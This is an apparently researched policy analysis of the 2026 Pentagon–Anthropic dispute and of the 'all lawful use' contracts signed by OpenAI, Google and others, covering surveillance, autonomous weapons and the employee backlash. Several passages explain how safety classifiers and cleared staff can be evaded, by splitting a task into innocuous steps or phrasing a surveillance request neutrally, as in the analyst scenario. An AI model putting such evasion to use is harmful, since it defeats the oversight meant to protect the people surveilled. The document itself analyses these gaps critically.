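The Pentagon's third concern was that uncertainty about a supplier is itself dangerous. Planners told Albergotti they feared building an operation around Palantir's software and then finding out partway through that a restriction kept them from using it. He recalls that Elon Musk reportedly cut off Starlink, a satellite internet service, during a Ukrainian operation. In 2025, Claude unexpectedly refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic had to help fix the problem. A refusal like that during combat could get people killed.

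Michael went further in his memo, warning that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a war. Anthropic gave the court unrebutted evidence that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the military has installed it. The government's lawyers then relied on a better argument, that Anthropic could train its moral and policy judgements into a future model without telling anyone. The Pentagon reduces this risk by testing each new version and deciding when to install it. But no test covers every situation, and Hegseth's January strategy calls for the latest models to be in use within 30 days of public release, which leaves little time for testing. Still, the government conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other model whose workings are opaque, but said it did not trust the company.

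Albergotti thinks AI companies should behave more like a fighter jet manufacturer, which might warn the air force that the plane becomes unreliable above a certain G force but would not demand a promise never to exceed it. This is a good objection to the ban on autonomous weapons, because Anthropic's reason for the ban is reliability, and the Pentagon can weigh a warning about that for itself. The objection is weaker when the people at risk are bystanders, who have not accepted the danger as a pilot has. It does not apply to surveillance, which Anthropic opposes even if the software works perfectly.

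### Does "lawful" mean democratically approved?

A practice has clear democratic approval when Congress debates it and votes to allow it, but much of what the Pentagon may lawfully do never went through that process. For example, Congress has not forbidden agencies to use AI to build a profile of every American from purchased records, but it never voted to allow this either. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, blames the whole dispute on Congress's failure to set substantive rules for military AI.

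The Pentagon can reply that legislators sometimes stay silent on purpose, leaving a matter to the executive. Amodei noted that members of both parties have opposed buying such data, but they may still lack a majority. When the law doesn't address a question, somebody still has to decide it, and an elected president has a better claim to do so than the head of a company.

That reply is weaker for autonomous weapons, where the main limit is Directive 3000.09, a policy the department wrote for itself. Hegseth's January strategy created a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" with authority to waive any requirement that is not in a statute. Read literally, that could include the directive, though nothing public shows the board has used its authority that way. In June the president ordered a revision of the directive, meant to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", as quoted by the Office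 of Senator Ruben Gallego. A week later Gallego (2026), whose vote the revision did not need, wrote to Hegseth asking how the department would reduce the risks if the new version shortened testing or weakened human judgement over the use of force.

The Secretary's power to change such rules does not make an "any lawful use" clause undemocratic, since Congress can overrule him and voters can replace the president. But Congress and voters would usually react only after a change had taken effect, and only if they had heard about it.

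None of this gives a company the authority to fill the gap. In a television interview that Pirate Wires quotes, Amodei said that the law had not "caught up" and that, for the time being, Anthropic was seeing the technology "on the front line". That knowledge gives Congress good reason to listen to Anthropic, but no public body chose the company's two red lines or can amend them.

### Refusing to sell

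Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military decisions. But seizing a power means exercising one that belongs to someone else, and the government has no general right to a particular company's help. Anthropic's refusal did not make any operation illegal or stop the Pentagon from carrying it out with other tools. Hegseth had said three days earlier that he had plenty of other vendors.

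The accusation is more serious if the other vendors are not ready. In February Claude was the only frontier model on the Pentagon's classified networks, and the senior official admitted to Axios that rivals were "just behind" in specialised government work. When an army is about to go to war and depends on one supplier, that supplier gains real power over what the army can do by refusing. Amodei reduced that power by offering to keep Claude available for as long as the Pentagon needed it, on the terms Anthropic had proposed. The Pentagon had also accepted both restrictions in earlier contracts, so Anthropic was defending existing terms rather than adding new ones in a crisis.

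Freedom of contract also entitled the Pentagon to choose a supplier without red lines, and Anthropic never disputed this. But an ordinary buyer does not forbid other companies to trade with a seller it has dropped. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the earlier threats executive overreach that would also signal to other companies what the government was willing to do to them. On 5 March a group of national security, business and technology leaders from both parties raised similar concerns in a letter to the heads of the armed services committees, published in the Foundation for American Innovation's *Defense and AI Leaders on Pentagon’s Attack on Anthropic* (2026).

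Each side has also questioned the other's motives. Michael told Pirate Wires that he believed Anthropic had leaked the negotiations to recruit OpenAI's researchers and win customers who dislike Trump. According to The Next Web, Michael's financial disclosures show that he held stock in xAI, a competitor of Anthropic. Neither point settles who was right about the contract. An official's possible conflict of interest is more troubling than a company's commercial motives, though, because the official was using public power.

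### Compelling a supplier the government distrusts

The Defense Production Act dates from the Korean War and lets the president direct private industry for national defence. Agencies regularly use it to have their orders filled first. Hegseth was probably threatening to use it in a much rarer way, by forcing a company to accept a contract or dictating the conditions on which it supplies its services. Rozenshtein writes that these powers are largely untested and that whether the government could use them against Anthropic would depend on exactly what it demanded.

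If the government wanted the same model without the usage policy, its lawyers could argue that Claude was an existing product and only the terms of sale would change. Anthropic could answer that it offered unrestricted Claude to nobody, so the government was demanding a new product, which the Act does not clearly allow. Rozenshtein thinks the Act's broad wording slightly favours the government on this point. Forcing Anthropic to retrain the model would be harder to justify. Rozenshtein compares it to the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones, which one judge refused to order. Forced retraining might also violate Anthropic's freedom of speech.

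Amodei called the two threats "inherently contradictory", since one labelled Anthropic a security risk and the other labelled Claude essential to national security. But a government can need a product from a supplier it considers a risk. For example, a country that depends on gas from a neighbour it distrusts may reasonably try either to control the supply or to do without it. Hegseth also presented the two measures as alternatives.

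But the risk described in Section 3252 is that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a system. If the Pentagon feared that Anthropic would plant something harmful in its models, it would make little sense to force the company to keep supplying them, and even less to have it retrain them. The threats make more sense together if the Pentagon wanted the model on its own terms. Michael's hopeful email of 4 March also suggests this, and Judge Lin reached much the same conclusion when she later ruled the designation unlawful.

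The six-month phase-out is weaker evidence, because even a military that feared sabotage might need time to replace software during a war. Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026) describes a more telling provision in the removal order of 6 March. Units with no viable alternative could apply to keep using Claude after the deadline for "mission-critical activities," the ones in which sabotage would do the most damage.

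The government appears to have dropped the threat of compulsion by 27 February, as Lawfare noted at the time. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim had objected two days earlier. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026), Warren said that Congress had not passed the Act to help the administration "extort American companies". As Rozenshtein pointed out, Hegseth did not need to win in court if the threat alone made Anthropic give in.

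## The terms OpenAI and other labs accepted, from February 2026

While Anthropic was refusing the Pentagon's terms, two of its competitors accepted them. On 23 February 2026, the day before Secretary Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* reported that xAI had agreed to "all lawful use" of its model, Grok, on classified networks. OpenAI signed on 27 February, the day President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude. It had started negotiating only two days earlier, according to *A Tale of Three Contracts* by the blogger thezvi.

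OpenAI published extracts from the agreement and defended it in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The company lists mass domestic surveillance and the direction of autonomous weapons as red lines, much as Anthropic did, and adds high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit". Laperruque (2026), in *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense*, asked why the Pentagon would accept from one company the restrictions it had just punished another for demanding. Much of the answer is that the clauses OpenAI published prohibit less than the red lines in its blog post.

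### All lawful purposes

The agreement lets the Pentagon use OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes". Each use must also fit "applicable law, operational requirements, and well-established safety and oversight protocols", but the Pentagon decides what its operations require and writes many of the protocols. The clause therefore adds few limits beyond those already in law. Lawfare notes that the published terms set limits by referring to outside laws and policies, which in effect leaves the Pentagon to interpret them.

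Only an unlawful use would breach this clause, and government lawyers would be the first to judge whether a use was unlawful, sometimes in secret. Laperruque recalls the 2001 memos in which the Justice Department defended torture and dragnet surveillance of Americans as legal. Officials treated the memos as law for years before the government revoked them.

Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use*, a guest post by anonymous writers who consulted an expert in national security law, warns that the contract's later restrictions do not automatically override this broad permission. That may be too pessimistic, since courts usually let a specific prohibition prevail over a general permission. But a prohibition that bans only what the law bans would take little away from a permission to do everything lawful.

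### Weapons and automated decisions

The next clause bars the Pentagon from using the models to "independently direct autonomous weapons" wherever "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", so it has no effect where no rule requires that control. Astral Codex Ten knows of no statute specifically on autonomous weapons, which leaves Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's own policy. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", and a Pentagon lawyer could argue that a commander exercises that judgment by launching the weapon, so no human has to control it afterwards.

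The word "independently" narrows the clause further. If a model recommends a target and an officer approves it within seconds, the model is arguably not directing anything independently. Laperruque cites Israel's Lavender system, whose operators spent less than a minute on each AI-generated target and said they added only "a stamp of approval". The people who test or operate a weapon would probably be the first to notice a breach, and they work for the military or its contractors.

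The clause also prohibits the models from making other high-stakes decisions, but only those that the same laws and policies reserve for a human. If no rule requires a person to approve a loyalty score, for example, the published text does not stop the Pentagon from using a model to assign one. In September, OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans told The Intercept that the signed agreement allows no use "to direct autonomous weapons systems, or for high-stakes automated decisions". That prohibition is broader than the one in the published clause. An unpublished part of the contract may support his description, but the public cannot check.

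The most concrete duty in the published text requires the Pentagon to verify, before deploying AI in an autonomous or semi-autonomous system, that the system works as intended in realistic conditions. An auditor could check compliance by asking for the test reports, but has no similar way to check a standard like "appropriate". The duty covers how the Pentagon prepares a weapon and does not settle whether a person must approve each attack.

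### Unconstrained monitoring

For intelligence work, the February text requires the Pentagon to handle private information in line with the Fourth Amendment, the National Security Act of 1947, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA), Executive Order 12333, and directives that require a defined foreign intelligence purpose. It also bans "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information as consistent with these authorities".

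Almost every surveillance programme has some constraint, even if only an internal memo, so "unconstrained" excludes very little. "Private information" might exclude anything a broker sells. The final phrase is hard to parse, but it seems to tie the ban to laws that have permitted huge programmes. Laperruque notes that the government used one provision of FISA to collect Americans' phone records in bulk for a decade, and that it has gathered data on millions of people under Executive Order 12333. The National Security Agency (NSA) managed these programmes, and OpenAI says its agreement does not cover the NSA, but the programmes still show how much surveillance the government has considered compatible with the laws in the clause.

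The February text also bars using the models for domestic law enforcement except where "the Posse Comitatus Act and other applicable law" permit it, so OpenAI's promise again rules out roughly what existing law already prohibits. The 1878 act generally prevents the army from enforcing civilian law unless Congress or the Constitution has authorised it.

The people under surveillance would rarely notice a breach of these terms. Inspectors general, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court or the congressional intelligence committees might notice one, but they would enforce the statutes rather than OpenAI's contract.

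### The additions of 2 March

Critics quickly found these gaps, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the Pentagon's Emil Michael to rework the text. TechRadar's *The biggest losers in all of this are everyday people* quotes Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, conceding that the original language left "legitimate questions unanswered". On 2 March OpenAI published an addition that bars the Pentagon, "consistent with applicable laws", from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of "U.S. persons and nationals". According to the addition, the Pentagon understands this to prohibit "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring", including through the purchase or use of "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 3 March that the parties had not yet formally signed the new language.

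The mention of purchased data is a real concession. Brad Carson, a former Army general counsel, wrote in comments reproduced by thezvi that a ban on using commercial datasets for intelligence would go beyond current law. The concession is also hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's public position that a company may not add its own limits to the law.

The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" weaken the addition because they may leave Americans unprotected when the military collects their data while looking for somebody else. Laperruque gives the example of US Special Operations Command, which bought location data from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. If only 1% of the users were American, the military obtained location data on 980,000 Americans, arguably without deliberately tracking any of them. EFF, a digital rights group, compares such terms to "weasel words", which is what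 lawyers call language that protects one side from real accountability when it violates a contract.

"Consistent with applicable laws" may be a reminder that the law still applies, but a Pentagon lawyer could read it as limiting the ban to surveillance that is already illegal. Carson also found it odd that the text records what "the Department understands" instead of stating that the limitation prohibits these things. The weaker phrase might help the Pentagon in a dispute, although it puts the department's interpretation in writing.

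OpenAI also announced that the Pentagon had "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the services without a new agreement. This would be the easiest term to police, since OpenAI could presumably see which agencies have accounts. But OpenAI described the term without quoting a clause, and The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* noted that outsiders could not tell whether it was binding. Carson doubted that it was in the contract, because it would keep the models from agencies whose analysis the military needs in a war like the one with Iran.

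Even a binding exclusion would have gaps. Laperruque asks whether intelligence staff on a joint task force could use the models, or ask another office to run a search for them. Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, reportedly said that the contract excluded work under Title 50, the part of federal law that covers most intelligence activity. Such work can look much like work under Title 10, which covers ordinary military operations. Nolan (2026) points out in *OpenAI's Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* that the Defense Intelligence Agency works partly under each.

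Poulson found that OpenAI's separate contract with Cyber Command was also active when the company announced the exclusion. Cyber Command is a military command rather than an intelligence agency, but Paul Nakasone, who now sits on OpenAI's board, once ran both it and the NSA.

### Filters, servers and cleared staff

OpenAI relies on other safeguards besides the contract's wording. It says it has "full discretion" over its safety stack, that the models run only in the cloud, and that engineers and safety researchers with security clearances will be "in the loop".

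If someone on the classified network makes a forbidden request, the model may refuse because OpenAI trained it to. If the model complies, a classifier, a separate program that screens requests and answers, may block or flag the exchange. An OpenAI employee with a security clearance could then examine the record and raise the matter with the Pentagon. Cloud deployment helps because OpenAI can run and update its classifiers on the servers, which it could not do if the military kept its own copy of the model on a drone or a laptop.

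In principle, these safeguards enforce a contract better than a written policy can, because a filter can stop a breach before it does any harm, without the company first having to win a lawsuit. But a classifier works from the text of a request, which may not show its purpose, and a user can divide a forbidden task into steps that each look harmless. Cleared staff see only the work the Pentagon lets them see, and the expert Astral Codex Ten consulted was very sceptical that the Pentagon would keep them meaningfully involved in sensitive settings.

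The safety stack may also conflict with the contract's opening clause. If the Pentagon may use a model for every lawful purpose, it can object that a filter blocking lawful requests deprives it of something it bought. According to thezvi, both sides in the Anthropic negotiations believed that an "all lawful use" clause would make it illegal to design a safety stack that refuses lawful and otherwise safe requests. OpenAI evidently disagrees. A clause giving OpenAI control of the stack could settle the question, but OpenAI has not published one, and the government redacted the contract's section on "System Oversight".

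The Pentagon, however, has asked OpenAI for models with "minimal refusal rates". A stricter classifier might count as a material modification under the White House's June memorandum, in which case OpenAI would need permission from the customer whose conduct the classifier is supposed to check.

OpenAI claimed that its agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's. But thezvi, who relies partly on private sources, reports that Anthropic's arrangement also had trained refusals, monitoring classifiers and engineers on site. However, Judge Lin's order lists as an undisputed fact that Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude. If that is correct, OpenAI's ability to monitor use would be an advantage over Anthropic's arrangement, provided it works as the company describes.

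### Autonomous weapons and the cloud

OpenAI also argues that the cloud-only rule prevents its models from powering fully autonomous weapons, because such weapons would need a model on the device itself ("edge deployment"). This is partly true. An enemy can jam a drone's radio link, which would cut it off from a model on a distant server. Delay is also a problem, because a drone flying at 30 metres a second covers 60 metres while it waits two seconds for an answer, which is too far if it is chasing a moving car.

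Choosing a target can take much longer than steering towards it, though. A model on a server could study drone video, pick out a building and send the coordinates to a missile with no human involved, and a delay of two seconds would hardly matter. As Astral Codex Ten points out, people already steer drones from a distance, and an AI in the cloud could do the same. The blogger thezvi reports that Anthropic considered a cloud restriction meaningless because the military would run the models in the cloud anyway. The restriction would keep OpenAI's models out of drones that have to operate under jamming, but it leaves many other autonomous weapons possible.

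Bloomberg's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic's* reports that OpenAI joined a team led by Applied Intuition in a $100 million Pentagon contest for voice-controlled drone swarms. OpenAI's models would turn spoken commands into digital instructions. They would not control the drones, integrate weapons or select targets, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026). OpenAI considers this compatible with its usage policy. That is reasonable if a person really makes the decisions, but a mistranslated command could still send a swarm to the wrong place.

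### Today's law and tomorrow's

OpenAI says a later change in the law would not loosen the contract's limits, because the contract refers to surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today". In the published text, only the reference to Directive 3000.09 has a full date, 25 January 2023. "FISA Act of 1978" is the usual legal name for a statute that Congress has amended many times, so the year does not show which version applies. Elsewhere the text refers to "applicable law" and "Department policy", which would normally mean the rules in force when the military uses the model.

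Mulligan said OpenAI intended "applicable law" to mean "the law applicable at the time the contract is signed". Astral Codex Ten and the expert it consulted considered this reading highly unusual. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told Nolan that nothing OpenAI had released would prevent the Pentagon from changing its policies. Another clause might do so, and thezvi thinks the dated reference to the directive could hold up.

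The point may soon matter in practice, because the president ordered a revision of the directive in June. If the new version cuts some of the testing, OpenAI can argue that its contract still requires the 2023 tests. It would have a harder time making that argument about the ban on directing autonomous weapons, which depends on "Department policy" without giving a date. Even if OpenAI is right that the whole contract preserves today's law, it would also preserve the gaps in that law, including the one that lets agencies buy personal data.

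### What OpenAI can do about a breach

The only remedy OpenAI names is ending the contract. "As with any contract, we could terminate it," the company wrote, adding that it did not expect a violation. OpenAI would first have to find out about the breach, and it would need to be confident in its own interpretation because the published terms don't identify anyone who could settle a disagreement over whether a use is lawful. Ending the contract also would not undo a strike or delete a file on someone's movements. OpenAI could perhaps sue, but much of the evidence would be classified.

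By the time OpenAI published these terms, the Pentagon had shown how it could treat a supplier in a dispute with it. OpenAI told the government that it should not designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, but nothing in the published terms protects OpenAI from the same designation. OpenAI's threat to leave would have been strongest in the spring, when the Pentagon had few alternatives to Claude, and it weakened as the Pentagon signed more suppliers.

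A milder option is a working group of labs, cloud companies and Pentagon officials, which the Pentagon planned to convene and OpenAI promised to join. The group might catch misunderstandings early, but OpenAI's description of it doesn't include legislators or independent auditors.

### An analyst with purchased phone records

Suppose an analyst works at a military headquarters that is preparing to send troops to an American city. She has a file that the Pentagon bought from a data broker, which lists times and coordinates for each phone under a code instead of a name. She asks OpenAI's model to find the phones of US residents who attended two recent demonstrations and work out where each phone usually is overnight. With 200,000 phones and a reading every 15 minutes, a month of data has 576 million rows. No person could read them all, but the model can write a program to sort them. Most of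 the overnight locations will be people's homes, so she can easily look up who lives there.

In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment generally requires the government to get a warrant before obtaining a person's location history from a phone company. This file, however, came from a broker. Understanding AI's *The Pentagon's bombshell deal with OpenAI, explained* quotes an internal memo in which the Defense Intelligence Agency wrote that it "does not construe the Carpenter decision to require a judicial warrant" when it buys or uses commercial data for intelligence. According to Laperruque, no independent court has ruled on such purchases, and the executive branch has never published its legal reasoning. To challenge the purchase, a resident would first have to learn that her phone was in the file.

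The surveillance statutes probably do not stop the analyst either. FISA mainly regulates how the government acquires communications, and she isn't intercepting any. The government has also long maintained that searching data it already holds is not "surveillance". Agencies buy large datasets under Executive Order 12333 on the theory that they pick up Americans' records only incidentally.

She would have trouble justifying her purpose. OpenAI's February clause refers to directives that require a defined foreign intelligence purpose, and a local demonstration does not meet that requirement unless she has evidence of a foreign connection. But her superiors might describe the work as protecting troops and argue that it is therefore not an "intelligence activity" and that this part of the clause does not apply.

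The original ban on "unconstrained monitoring" offers little protection. Axios noted that it covered only "private information", which left out the location, browsing and financial data that brokers sell. The Pentagon could also argue that a search to answer a specific question is not "unconstrained". But Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, said publicly that the agreement did not permit analyzing bulk data bought from brokers. Mulligan said the Pentagon had "no legal authority" for such work, but The Intercept reported that the Pentagon had told Senator Ron Wyden that the Defense Intelligence Agency's lawyers approved it. A contract that permits all lawful uses does not protect a lab's red line when the lab and its customer disagree about what is lawful.

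In plain English, the amended clause seems to forbid the request, because the analyst is deliberately using commercial data to find out where people in the United States go. Carson imagined a hostile Pentagon lawyer arguing that "surveillance" in intelligence law means acquiring communications, so analysing a purchased file does not count, and that "tracking" and "monitoring" imply something that continues over time. On that reading, the military could still ask who in Tulsa had a Samsung phone near 41st Street on 2 March.

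The argument works better for Carson's single question than for the analyst's request, since most people would call it tracking to follow the same phones for a month. The word "deliberate" does not help the Pentagon much either, because the analyst asked about residents on purpose. It would help more if she had asked for every phone that visited a foreign consulate and Americans happened to turn up in the results. The term "U.S. persons" leaves another gap. It generally covers citizens and permanent residents, so a foreign student could fall outside the clause, and the file does not show anyone's citizenship.

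Whether anybody notices depends on how she phrases the request. If she mentions the demonstrations, the model may refuse or a classifier may flag the exchange. If she asks only for a table of each code's most common night-time coordinates, the software cannot detect that a broker sold the data, although coordinates in an American city are a clue. A cleared engineer who saw the exchange could ask questions. If OpenAI then objected and the Pentagon's lawyers disagreed, the company would have to give way or use its only named remedy, ending the contract.

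### Google, xAI and the companies that signed in May

OpenAI asked the Pentagon to make the same terms available to every lab, but Google appears to have accepted looser ones. On 27 April, Google amended its contract to put its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose", according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*. Most of the public information about the terms comes from a report in The Information, which The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon* attributes to one person familiar with the matter.

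That report describes an understanding that the military should not use Google's models for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal* reports that the contract gives Google no veto over how the government uses them. Anthropic's lawyers had rejected similar language, fearing that "as appropriate" would let the Pentagon escape the restrictions. The oversight condition in Google's version could also be read as applying to surveillance, which would allow mass surveillance if someone supervised it.

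Control of the filters is probably the most important difference between Google's deal and OpenAI's. OpenAI says it keeps full discretion over its safety stack, whereas Google agreed to adjust its safety settings when the government asks, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). The wording of these contracts does so little to restrain the Pentagon that a lab that gives up control of its filters also gives up its main way of enforcing a red line. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, wrote that Google was relying on "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". Google said it remained committed to the consensus against such uses without appropriate human oversight.

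Google can still choose which projects to join. It withdrew in February from the $100 million drone swarm contest after an internal ethics review, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Tom's Hardware. Axios reported that xAI was the only frontier lab to bid for the contest's drone software itself.

On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) lists Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Reflection, SpaceX (by then the owner of xAI) and Oracle, which joined hours after the others. The approval covers networks for secret data and for the most highly classified systems. Some of the companies already had contracts, while others were still working out the details. Army Times' *Pentagon freezes out Anthropic as it signs deals with AI rivals* (2026) quotes the Pentagon describing the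 purpose as "lawful operational use". The announcements did not include prices or dates when the models would be available.

Michael said the new suppliers included open-source developers so that the Pentagon would never again depend on a single partner. One of them is Reflection, which DW describes as an open-source AI start-up, though Warren noted in July that it had yet to release a model publicly. A military with its own copy of an open model can run it without the developer's filters or staff. If the Pentagon uses Reflection's models that way, it will control the whole safety stack.

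| Company | Date (2026) | Lawful-use wording | Stated limits | Control of the safety stack | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI (SpaceX) | Reported 23 February; in the May announcement | "All lawful use" | None published | Unknown | An official's confirmation and the May announcement |
| OpenAI | 27 February; additions published 2 March | "All lawful purposes" | Conditional limits on autonomous weapons, automated decisions and domestic surveillance, including with purchased data | OpenAI, by its own account | Extracts on its website and a heavily redacted contract |
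| Google | 27 April | "Any lawful government purpose" | Reportedly, no domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without "appropriate" human oversight | Google reportedly adjusts it at the government's request | Press reports and company statements |
| NVIDIA, Reflection | 1 May | "Lawful operational use" | None published | Unknown; the Pentagon could run open models itself | The May announcement |
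| Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Oracle | 1 May | "Lawful operational use" | None published | Unknown | The May announcement |

The contracts may contain limits even where the table has gaps. Google's and xAI's classified terms may include clauses as detailed as OpenAI's, and the cloud companies may have left such limits to the labs whose models they host.

In her July letter, Warren asked the Pentagon for the full text of all eight agreements. She wanted to know whether the terms were identical, whether OpenAI's had changed since February, and whether the Pentagon had offered any of the companies language it had refused to give Anthropic. She also asked whether the contracts allow incidental surveillance and whether the military uses AI to analyse purchased location data, the two points the published clauses leave most open. She requested answers by 20 July, in unclassified form as far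 as possible.

The Pentagon went ahead with the new suppliers. By 11 September, it had begun to deploy other frontier models tuned for military use and was close to moving all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models, with October as the target, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026).

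## How lab leaders answered the backlash in 2026

Hardly anyone outside the Pentagon could check or enforce the terms OpenAI and Google had accepted. Most of the pressure on the two companies in 2026 came from their employees and customers, who could sign a letter, resign or delete an app. OpenAI announced changes to its contract within three days of signing it. Google's employees sent the company a similar letter in April, but it went ahead with its deal.

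### Letters, a resignation and a court brief

In the last week of February, before OpenAI signed its Pentagon deal, employees of Google and OpenAI began adding their names to an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided". They urged their leaders to "stand together" and keep refusing to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines* reported an early count of 175 signatories from Google and nearly 50 from OpenAI. The total soon reached nearly 900, with 796 from Google and 98 from OpenAI, according to ChatAI's *OpenAI Amends Pentagon AI Deal After Altman Calls Rollout ‘Opportunistic and Sloppy’*.

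The signatories at OpenAI seemed to have won when Axios published *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026) on 27 February, but that night the company announced its agreement with the Pentagon. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal* that Leo Gao, who works on alignment at OpenAI, accused the company on X of accepting "all lawful purposes" and then adding "window dressing". Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, told employees to assume by default that the company had "caved + framed it as not caving", though he acknowledged that some of those involved believed they had achieved a fair outcome.

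Caitlin Kalinowski, who had led hardware and robotics at OpenAI since November 2024, resigned. She said surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation were "lines that deserved more deliberation than they got". She objected mainly to how the company had made the decision, and Altman later conceded much of her complaint.

In March more than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, filed an amicus brief (a submission from people who are not parties to a case) in support of Anthropic. They signed in a personal capacity. *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026) quotes their warning that punishing Anthropic would damage America's "industrial and scientific competitiveness". Unlike a letter to a chief executive, the brief went to a court that could issue binding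 orders, but it concerned the government's conduct and contained no requests to the signatories' own employers.

In April, close to 600 Google employees signed a letter against the classified contract when news of it leaked, and the number later reached about 1,000, Nolan reports. Nearly 4,000 had signed the 2018 letter against Project Maven. Google's management told staff in a memo that the company "proudly" works with the US military and would continue to. A researcher at Google DeepMind said many colleagues did not know about the contract, because Google had never clearly told them it was negotiating or had signed one. The closest Google came to a reply was an internal memo on "responsible AI" and military partnerships that did not acknowledge the agreement.

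Critics had less influence over Google's contract than over OpenAI's earlier one. The employees' position was weaker because Google could point to competitors that had already signed, layoffs had made people more cautious, and OpenAI had drawn most of the anger two months before. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor who studies the future of AI at Cambridge, called Google's terms "strictly weaker" than OpenAI's on the available evidence and found it "disappointing" that they had not provoked the same debate.

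### The campaign against ChatGPT

OpenAI also faced a campaign called QuitGPT, which urged people to cancel ChatGPT, and many switched to Claude. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) gives figures from the app-data firm Sensor Tower. On 28 February, US uninstalls of ChatGPT rose 295% from the day before, and one-star reviews rose 775%. Claude, which had ranked 124th in Apple's US store a month earlier, reached first place. On 2 March, its US downloads exceeded ChatGPT's for the first time.

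These percentages make the damage look larger than it probably was. ChatGPT's mobile audience was still 60 times the size of Claude's, so if 1% of ChatGPT's users had moved to Claude, Claude's audience would have grown by 60%. ChatGPT's daily users in the United States fell 13% on the Saturday and 5% on the Sunday but were only 2% below the previous week. Worldwide use rose 3% on the Monday. Sensor Tower gave rates of change but not the number of uninstalls, so its figures don't show how many people left or how many came back in April.

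Open Magazine's *'QuitGPT'* reports the organisers' own figure of more than 2.5 million online participants, which is harder to interpret because it is unclear how many of them had been paying customers or cancelled anything. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) notes that people online also cited a $25 million donation by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to a political group supporting Trump as a reason for leaving. People who delete an app are not a representative sample of the public, so these figures are a poor substitute for a poll.

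Few people protested in the street. Business Insider's *I was at a QuitGPT protest* reported 40 to 50 protesters outside OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters on 3 March. Several of their concerns went beyond the Pentagon. A march later that month drew nearly 200 people, but Tech Newsday's *AI safety groups protest in San Francisco, demand development pause* (2026) reports that it began outside Anthropic's office and the marchers wanted all the leading labs to stop developing frontier systems.

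OpenAI's contract additions of 2 March are the one concrete result of the backlash. Employees, customers and lawyers were all complaining at once, so it is hard to separate their influence, but together they did move the company. Over the weekend OpenAI's Katrina Mulligan had said, "We can't protect against a government agency buying commercially available datasets." By Monday the company had proposed wording that addressed the use of purchased data. The protesters on 3 March also wanted a public and legally binding promise to stay out of mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. OpenAI has made public promises since, but a customer who relied on them probably could not enforce them, because the contract is between OpenAI and the Pentagon.

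### Altman and the elected government

Altman spent the evening of 28 February taking questions on X, and Slashdot's *Sam Altman Answers Questions on X.com About Pentagon Deal, Threats to Anthropic* reproduces much of the session. His broadest argument was that "unelected leaders of private companies" should not have as much power as an elected government. He was surprised that so many critics trusted technology executives over officials who answer to Congress and the voters. He said it might be better if the government itself built artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can), though he thought this unlikely.

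This argument would be decisive against a lab that wanted to approve military operations one by one. It explains less well why OpenAI signed this contract, since until that week the company had planned to do only unclassified work.

Unlike most company statements, Altman's answer names a forum, but that forum is also the customer. Asked whether OpenAI would switch off its models if the Pentagon broke the rules, he said it would, but not over a disagreement with a lawful military decision. "We trust their authority," he wrote. If the government decides what is lawful and the company defers to that decision, OpenAI has almost nothing left to explain about how the military uses its models. It would still be accountable for what it sells, and deferring to voters does not remove that responsibility. The White House's June memorandum later cast doubt even on the promise to switch the models off.

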